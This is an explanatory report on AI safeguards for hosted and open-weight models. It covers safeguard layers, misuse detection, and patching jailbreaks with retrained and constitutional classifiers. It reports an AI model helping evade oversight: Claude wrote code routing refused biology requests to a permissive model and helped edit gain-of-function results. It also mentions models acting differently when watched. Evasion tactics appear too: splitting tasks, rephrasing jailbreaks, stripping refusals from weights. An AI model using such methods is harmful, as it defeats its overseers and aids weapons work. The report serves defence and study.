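# Can AI safeguards be added after deployment? Hosted models compared with released weights

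## Where safeguards sit and who can change them

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself and build others into the software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Testing before launch does not find every weakness. Users may later discover a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Researchers may also show that the model can help with a task nobody had tested. Who can respond to these discoveries depends mostly on where the model's weights are.

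Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They determine how it behaves, and whoever holds them can run the model, given enough computing power. Users of a hosted model reach it only through servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and the weights stay on those servers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review prepared with help from over 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. People often call such models "open source", although most of them are released without the training code and data. This difference matters little for safeguards, since the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

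### From request to answer on a hosted service

When a request reaches a hosted chatbot, the service checks whether the account that sent it may use the model and how many requests that account has already made. The service then puts a system prompt before the request. This is a block of standing instructions that the operator writes and users do not normally see. Next, the text may go through a classifier, which flags or blocks harmful exchanges and is either a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal signals. If the classifier flags nothing, the main model generates an answer piece by piece, and a second classifier can check the answer as it forms and cut it short.

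Operators respond to an alarm according to how serious it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes operators blocking or altering the answer, ending the session, passing the exchange to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police. Bengio and colleagues list other things operators can monitor, including the hardware and the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Few services will use all of these measures at once, but they all depend on the model running on the operator's own machines, which is also what makes deployment corrections possible. A deployment correction is a change that a developer makes to a model already in use, from adding a filter to withdrawing the model entirely.

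*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a system's capabilities, lists what a hosting developer can do after launch: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. If the developer also runs the same model as a service, it keeps them over the hosted version.

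### The layers and how fast they change

Developers can apply the earliest safeguard before training, by removing hazardous documents from the training text so that the model never learns the material. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company did this for its two open-weight models of August 2025, reusing filters built for GPT-4o. Correcting a mistake at this stage requires training the model again, which takes a lot of computing. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to running 10,000 chips continuously for nearly nine days, not counting work on the data or testing.

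Filtering training data holds up comparatively well on a downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argue that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. This is slightly too strong because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the protection weakens once someone gives the model the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training. Filtering also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, since material on pathogens serves vaccine research as well as weapons.

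Refusal training comes next and teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals, or reward the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. The result is again a set of weights. On a hosted service, the developer can train the model further, test the new version and switch all users to it. The tests have to check for over-refusal as well as missed refusals, because heavy-handed training makes the model decline legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

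Every downloaded copy of a model includes its refusals, which keep working if the user leaves them alone. But anyone who holds the weights can tamper with the model by changing its weights or internal workings, and refusals are comparatively easy to remove this way. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, but by their own account of data filtering, filtering also continues to apply and is more durable.

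Safeguards in the system prompt are text stored on a server, separate from the model's weights. The operator can rewrite them in minutes, though a careful operator will test the new wording first. How well the model follows them depends on its training. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to give priority to the system message when instructions conflict, followed by the application developer's instructions and then the user's. This ranking protects the operator's rules on a hosted service, but whoever runs a downloaded copy writes the system message, so the same training gives that person's instructions the highest priority.

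Operators can put some kinds of input and output classifiers to work faster than others. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model given written instructions to judge whether a text is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind as relatively simple to set up but costly to run on large volumes of text. Classifiers that developers train for the purpose take longer to build but cost less per request. Probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal signals, cost the least to run. They generally need retraining for each new version of the model, but this is often quick.

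None of these classifiers is part of the main model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that developers attach such filters to the code that runs the model, without changing the model's own behaviour. Whoever holds the weights chooses that code. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can add its own classifiers, and many will have good reasons to. OpenAI tells developers that in some contexts they will need extra safeguards to match those in its hosted products. It published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems.

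Account rules and identity checks apply to users and may not depend on the text of a request. A service can refuse users below a certain age or in certain regions, and it can ask for proof of identity. A provider can also block a user of a remote interface at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). A person running a downloaded copy has no account for the provider to block.

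Access tiers let an operator give different people different versions of the safeguards. In one example from the Frontier Model Forum, verified medical researchers working on vaccines get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Tiers depend on account checks and fail without them. Tse and colleagues point out that a public release of weights exposes the model to every kind of actor, from casual users to well-funded teams, with no way to admit some and exclude others.

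The Frontier Model Forum compares methods by effort but doesn't give durations, so the times below are rough estimates based on the work each change involves.

| Layer | Where it sits | Who can change it | Likely time for a change | Does it bind someone who has downloaded the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In the weights, as knowledge the model lacks | The developer, by training again | Weeks to months | Largely, until someone adds the missing knowledge |
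| Refusal training | In the weights, as learned behaviour | The developer, by further training; also anyone who holds a copy | Days to weeks, with testing | Only while the holder leaves it in place |
| System prompt | Text on the operator's servers | The operator | Minutes to hours | No; the holder writes a new one |
| Input and output classifiers | Software around the model | The operator | Hours for a new instruction or threshold; days to weeks for a newly trained classifier | No, unless the holder installs them |
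| Account rules and identity checks | The service's account system | The operator | Minutes to block one account; weeks for a new identity check | No; there is no account |
| Access tiers | The service's policy and account system | The operator | Hours to close a tier; weeks to design one | No; every holder has the same weights |

The safeguards that an operator can change within hours all stay on the server, so a downloaded model comes with only those that take longer to change. If the developer reworks these, it can only offer the result as a new version. Bengio and colleagues note that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt it.

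### Between open and closed

Most models are neither completely secret nor completely open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API (an interface through which other software sends requests), downloadable, and fully open. The levels describe what outsiders can obtain. Tracking who holds the weights at each level helps show who can correct a model after launch.

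At the closed end, the developer runs its own service and can change any layer. If a cloud partner runs the model, the two companies share control. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that authorised Microsoft employees review exchanges there when the automatic classifiers are not confident enough. Either company can then act on a new risk if the other is slow to notice it, but the developer's correction may have to wait until the partner installs it.

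A developer can also put closed weights on a customer's machines, encrypted so that they run only with a specific key or on trusted hardware. Because the developer no longer has the machines, it depends on the encryption to protect the weights.

Only approved applicants can get a gated download. The developer can reject new applicants but has no technical control over copies already downloaded. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable systems because recipients can pass the files on to colleagues or strangers, but she still considers it a useful barrier. She cites Stable Diffusion to show how briefly such an arrangement can last. Stability AI offered the image generator as a hosted model in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A free download doesn't have the barrier that gating provides.

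How people use a model in practice depends on more than how it was released. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the equipment and skill to use it). They estimated in 2025 that running DeepSeek's v3 model locally needed eight high-end chips costing at least $256,000. Many users of a model that size will prefer to rent it from a hosting company, which can filter requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model would. A host can therefore control how some people use released weights, even though no one controls their use by people who run the model themselves.

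This may not be very reassuring. According to OpenAI, the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which puts local use within reach of hobbyists. Users also don't need the skill to alter a model themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish a derivative, a modified copy that others can download.

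### A step in one direction

A developer can move a model along this range towards openness at any time, but cannot close it again once its weights are released. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, because people can then copy, modify and pass them on without the developer's knowledge. There is little dispute about this, and even OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in presenting its open models as safe, wrote that after release it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access if attackers altered them.

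The asymmetry changes what a developer has to estimate before launch. The first estimate is exposure, the expected number of successful misuses over a stated period. That period can be short for a hosted model, because the developer can review the evidence a month later and tighten a classifier, but for published weights it lasts as long as anyone keeps a useful copy. The second is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk depends heavily on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. Keeping a model hosted prevents less misuse if an equally capable open-weight model is already available.

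Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the danger threshold lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one of equal capability, because a hosted model's safeguards can reduce some of the risk. The argument is sound if the host uses its powers well, an assumption they acknowledge. They also note that customers have overridden the safeguards of hosted models when developers let them train the models further.

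A developer that withholds a model's weights at first can still decide later whether to release them. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, deciding on each step based on what the previous one showed. Tse and colleagues describe this process for Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Until it released the weights, Z.AI could have stopped or reversed the rollout.

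## How misuse and failures are detected in a hosted model

To correct a hosted model, a developer must first learn that something is wrong, either through its own systems or from outsiders. The web page *Threat Intelligence* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists four sources of leads for the company's investigators: detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and publicly available information.

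### Signals from inside the service

Live classifiers give the fastest warning because they act while the user waits. They work best when the harm is visible in the text, but often it isn't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

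Developers can also review stored conversations later, using slower and more expensive models or human readers. A reviewer can read a month of conversations together and notice what a series of ordinary questions was leading to. Later review can also find failures of the model itself. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers and users intended, without delaying the model's work. Later review cannot stop the first harmful answer, and it needs a record of what happened.

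Comparing accounts can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Investigators look for linked accounts by comparing payment details, network addresses and traffic volumes. In its September report, Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of training its own models on Claude's answers, in a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 850 exchanges a day per account, which might look like a busy software team's usage to an investigator who saw only one account. Comparing accounts helps less when criminals use a genuine one. One group stole a company's API key, the credential its software uses to reach the model, and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks.

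Companies combine these methods. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and human investigations to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. After analysing these accounts, it updated its classifiers and probes to detect the behaviour of the most dangerous users. Nobody knows how many similar accounts Anthropic missed, so the number of bans is weak evidence of the share of misuse it caught.

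### Signals from outside

Victims and other companies see consequences that a model's developer cannot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a threat report published in July, describes an investigation that started with a lead from WhatsApp. A network based in Cambodia was using ChatGPT to write and translate messages for romance, investment and gambling scams, and to impersonate the police. Based on the scammers' messages, OpenAI thinks they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The messages mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify. It banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. Such cases are fairly common. In an earlier report, OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and described publicly since February 2024.

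Reports from ordinary users are harder to collect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to describe the difficulties practitioners face. One participant warned that most people ignore automatic requests for feedback and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Such reports may help a developer find wrong answers and unnecessary refusals, but a user who received help with a crime has no reason to report it.

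Outsiders paid to report flaws through bug bounties, independent researchers, and government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute mostly find weaknesses in safeguards rather than cases of people exploiting them. Their work can give a developer time to fix a jailbreak before criminals discover it. But testers can only try the attacks they think of, and they do not normally see what real users are doing.

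Even a good finding may not reach the right person. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who was unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security flaw, and they cite research that found no central body to receive such reports. One report that did get through led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 99% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the others. Each day it will flag 99 of the 100 harmful conversations, along with about 100,000 harmless ones.

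The service might then run a second check, for example with a larger model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose this check keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second check | About 94 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

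If a person needs five minutes to judge each alarm, reviewing the alarms from the classifier alone would take more than 8,300 hours a day. Adding the second check reduces this to about 91 hours, which a dozen people could manage. But it also means missing five more conversations a day, and most of the people whose conversations reach a human reader will still have done nothing wrong.

The example optimistically assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both confuse a vaccine researcher with a weapon maker, the second will remove fewer false alarms. The example also optimistically assumes that the developer knows the error rates, which it can measure only on conversations that someone has already labelled correctly. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that correct labels for live use often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist.

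A good lead narrows the search, so a larger share of the flagged conversations are harmful. Suppose half of the harmful conversations came from a group of accounts that together had only 1 million conversations a day. In that group, the same classifier would flag about 50 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones before any second check. A tip from another company, or a link to an account that the developer has already banned, can therefore help more than a slightly better classifier.

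The arithmetic also explains why developers do not block everything suspicious. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the false alarms will fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security researchers.

### The biological cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company believes no private firm had published such evidence about its own platform before. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Biology is often dual-use, meaning the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic based its judgements on the content of the work, the institutions involved and people's efforts to hide.

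One investigation began after a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. It aimed to change how well the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. Its investigators went further because civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute.

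A platform was found giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that retained no data, which hid the traffic's content. It also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform further through subscriptions taken out under new identities. Its customers still reached Claude through partners that retained no data. Claude wrote much of the code for diverting biology requests to more permissive models, because the developer had described the task as a way to reduce over-refusal.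 The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

The safeguards had more effect in a case involving bird flu. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude to plan work on how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of material, and the researcher used only two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic describes their help as limited and mainly clerical. This is evidence that classifiers can push a determined user towards a less capable model, at least while the developer's older models are the best alternative.

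Classifiers did not stop the other three cases. One account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, and Anthropic traced its logins to infrastructure also used by a group of banned accounts. One of the reseller's customers had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because it concerned ways of weakening a virus.

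The other two cases involved designing toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The classifier let nearly all of this work proceed, as Anthropic had intended, because it was built to keep novices from making known weapons, not to police new research by experts. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to establish than what a user intends to do with a toxin.

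Anthropic says it used its findings in its safeguards, enforcement and investigations, but it names no new biology classifier that resulted from the five cases. It did recently launch new classifiers for conventional weapons, covering explosives and weapons development. It had already given Claude Fable 5 stricter limits on biology because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help experts. It concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier cannot both allow beneficial expert research and prevent harmful research, and that only approved users should get the most advanced biological capabilities.

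Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its reading of the evidence. The sample is probably also skewed. Hidden locations and links to banned accounts made several of these users stand out. Someone doing equally dangerous work from a registered university account might go unnoticed. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

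### What monitoring misses

Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts is one of the more reliable ways to avoid detection. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building malware, but that its safeguards worked less consistently once the group spread the work over smaller sessions. Investigators can later reconstruct the task if all the parts came from one account or from accounts they have already linked.

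Reconstructing a task is harder when different companies hold its parts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each developer then sees only part of it. Companies do exchange leads, as in the WhatsApp case, but Rao and colleagues note that sharing has legal limits, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot pass on without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid disclosure. They also report that records can be hard to assemble even within a single service, because its components run on many machines that keep separate logs.

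Some harm happens entirely offline. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for weapons and had test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why. If the test had succeeded, Anthropic might never have learned of it. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic could ban the consultant, but the finished system runs on local servers with a local model, so a ban does not affect it. Developers cannot see how people use downloaded models like this one.

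Monitoring can fail even when the conversation is fully visible. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study patterns of use, cannot establish what a user intends. Monitoring can also miss model failures, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being watched, and a monitor would then record only its good behaviour. Human reviewers might notice more than software, but they struggle to keep pace with a large service. The participants also described monitoring as expensive, with little commercial reward for doing it well. The document collects practitioners' views and gives no failure rates, so it does not show which of these problems matters most.

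### Privacy and data retention

The methods that catch divided tasks require a company to keep what its customers write, and sometimes to read it. People discuss their health and relationships with chatbots, and businesses give chatbots contracts, patient records and unreleased software. Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, because a monitoring system that records more also reveals more about users. Removing names does not always protect users, since the times and details of their activity may still identify them.

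Many businesses negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI, for example, excludes these customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider cannot review past exchanges if a suspicious pattern emerges later.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that this was too little for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under its new rule, it would keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then delete them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required it to hold them longer. Customers could not choose zero retention, even through cloud partners. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that the rule overrode agreements they had already negotiated. In return, Anthropic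 promised not to train new models on the data, to use it only for safety and to log every time a person viewed it.

Anthropic said it needed the rule to detect attacks that span several requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company expected the rule to be unpopular and saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

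OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero data retention available to eligible customers of its most capable models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, which it published on 19 August 2026, acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only over several interactions, while OpenAI's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. The company therefore announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find such risks without retaining prompts and answers.

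CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after the June launch because of pressure from business customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in autumn 2026. Until then, eligible businesses could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic retaining any data.

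Technical details of both systems are scarce, so it is hard to judge how much detection they preserve. A log held by the customer could help catch an employee who misuses an honest company's account. It would be less useful against a customer like the chikungunya platform, which chose zero retention to hide, unless Anthropic could inspect the log without that customer's cooperation. In the September report, Anthropic still said that offering advanced biological capabilities safely requires, among other things, the visibility that data retention provides.

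## How safeguards on a hosted model are updated

When monitoring finds a working jailbreak, the developer of a hosted model can, within minutes, block the account that used it. Other people can still use the jailbreak until the developer changes the safeguard that failed. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) first proposed treating this kind of repair as a defence in its own right. Attackers had broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release, so the paper suggested that developers stop looking for a perfect defence and learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

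### One update from start to finish

Suppose a reviewer finds a conversation in which a jailbreak seems to have made the model explain something dangerous. The reviewer first has to confirm that the answer was harmful, since a model can comply and still write something useless. The developer then has one example, or perhaps a handful. A classifier trained on so few would mostly learn their wording, and an attacker could get past it by rephrasing.

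Generating variants of a jailbreak helps with this problem. Peng and colleagues showed a language model the observed jailbreak and had it write others in the same style for different harmful requests, aiming for 1,000 per type of attack. They then retrained a classifier on these variants, mixed with harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They adjusted the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, so that it would not refuse more requests than before.

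Next, the developer tests the new classifier on attacks that were not in its training data, because a good result on attacks it was trained on might only mean that it has memorised them. The developer also tests it on harmless requests, including specialised ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A random sample of conversations contains little chemistry, so a test that used one could easily miss the increase. The same problem arises in security work, where Anthropic expected the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to block some of professionals' routine tasks.

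The developer can then run the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, which engineers call a shadow deployment. The classifier scores real conversations while the old safeguards remain in force, and the developer counts how many it would have refused. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. They had set one of their earlier classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on live traffic it refused only 0.038%. The live rate could as easily have been higher than 0.1%, so such a trial is worth the wait.

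Finally, the operator switches the service to the new classifier, which then applies to every user's next request. Mistakes are still possible at this stage. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent success against their classifier was actually a software error. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the service kept sending text for up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A developer therefore has to test the running service as well as the classifier.

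### Changing the prompt, the classifier or the model

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the quickest repair. Peng and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the service adds a short text to every user's request. A language model wrote the text and revised it until the known attack failed and similar harmless requests still worked. This worked better than retraining the classifier when the researchers generated no variants of the attack. Using variants barely improved the added text, but it improved the retrained classifier so much that the classifier became the better defense. A prompt change therefore looks most useful as a stopgap while the developer prepares something stronger. Changing the prompt of a developer's own chatbot also does not affect businesses that use the model through an API and write their own prompts.

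Retraining a classifier takes longer but is still fairly cheap. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used a classifier with about 3 billion parameters, small enough to retrain every week on a single chip. They argue that because leading models are expensive to retrain, their safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. One classifier can also protect several models, unless it is a probe.

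Changing the model's weights has the widest effect, because the new behaviour carries over to every product that uses the model. OpenAI has recently worked on both classifiers and weights. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company added probes for GPT-5.6 and extended its safeguards to cover more universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a subject instead of just one. For GPT-6 Astra, it used new training techniques to make the model refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measured only refusals, so its classifiers might have blocked some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. The improvement also came with a new model, so anyone still using GPT-5.6 Sol did not benefit from it. The case of the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September report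 showed that users will sometimes choose an older model with weaker safeguards.

Training a model on the attacks that defeated it may fix less than developers hope. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the effects of such training did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code, which was one of their reasons for working on separate classifiers. A separate classifier also keeps working if a jailbreak defeats the model's refusals, a point Anthropic made about Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek.

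### How well patches carry over to new attacks

A patch that blocks only the reported jailbreak is of little use, since the attacker can change a few words and try again. Peng and colleagues tested whether a defence could also block attacks beyond the reported ones. They used six known types of attack on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each guarded by an input classifier. They gave the defence one successful example of each type, then tried new attacks of the same type and modified versions kept out of the training data.

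The retrained classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of the modified versions more than 15-fold. Much of this reduction came from the generated variants. Averaged over both kinds of attack, 12% succeeded when the researchers retrained the classifier without variants, and about 1.3% with the full set. A cheaper defence used filters that search for patterns in the text. It also cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but lost far more of its effect on the modified versions than the classifier did.

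These patches blocked more than the reported attacks. However, the researchers made the modified versions by changing attacks the classifier had already been trained on, and they did not adjust them in response to the patch as a real attacker would. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who learn how the defence works may be able to design attacks around it. The retrained classifier barely increased refusals on WildChat, but this may slightly understate the increase for harmless requests in general, because it had trained on other WildChat conversations and the original classifier probably had not.

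Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month of data. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later, the same detector missed 5.5%, because people had abandoned old jailbreaks and adopted new ones.

Weekly retraining prevented almost all of this decay. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained one caught 99.7%. People did not have to label the new data, because each week's detector labelled the latest requests and the next week's detector trained on those labels. This worked as well as training on correct labels for every request.

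The method needs an accurate first detector, because a weak one labels the jailbreaks it misses as harmless and the next version learns from those mistakes. When the researchers trained the first detector on one week of data instead of a month, and then retrained it monthly on its own labels, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% for a detector they never retrained. With correct labels, monthly retraining still reached 99.8%.

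The decay figures are rough evidence about today's services. The data come from an early period when people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand and shared them on public websites. Piet and colleagues generated around 3,000 of the jailbreaks as simulated traffic by repeatedly sampling 76 prompts from one such site based on user votes. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade this particular detector. Attackers who did try would probably make a fixed detector decay faster.

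Neither kind of retraining prepares a classifier for an attack that looks completely different from its training examples. Piet and colleagues tried their detector on two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were missing from its training data. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other. A second system caught 51% and 79%. It checked whether a suspicious prompt could also get the model to answer other harmful requests, rather than looking for familiar wording. It wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless requests, too many for people to review every alarm on a large service. But it could supply the first examples of a new attack, which the developer would confirm and use to retrain the main classifier.

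### Training on rules instead of past attacks

A developer can rely less on past attacks by teaching the classifier which subjects to block. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of requests and answers for each subject, and other software translates, rephrases and disguises them. The developer then uses the results to train separate classifiers for requests and answers. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

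Anthropic tested an early version with a bug bounty, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of their reports.

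This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which would have made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The new version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, while adding 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. With the same improvements applied to the wider set of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Bug bounty participants never attacked the improved version, so their 3,000 hours of testing were on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

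Further testing of Anthropic's two classifiers exposed weaknesses that came from judging requests and answers separately. Retraining the classifiers might not have fixed these weaknesses, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This increased the compute needed for classification by half, so they then looked for ways to reduce it. In the final design, a probe that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier that uses more. The decision depends on both scores. The service refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passes on, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

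The table compares the four systems tested. A serious weakness here means a jailbreak that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
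| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs far less than the earlier one. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker than the table may suggest, because it rests on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's failure rate, that many attempts would have uncovered between three and four serious weaknesses on average, and testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. This is better evidence that reading requests and answers together helps, although the questions, rewards and protected models varied.

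The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own table lists 0.073% for the earlier system. The 2025 figure is based on only 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations.

The bug bounty participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the required detail. They had not found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty without a winner is therefore weak evidence of what the most skilled attackers can do.

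### How long experts need to break current safeguards

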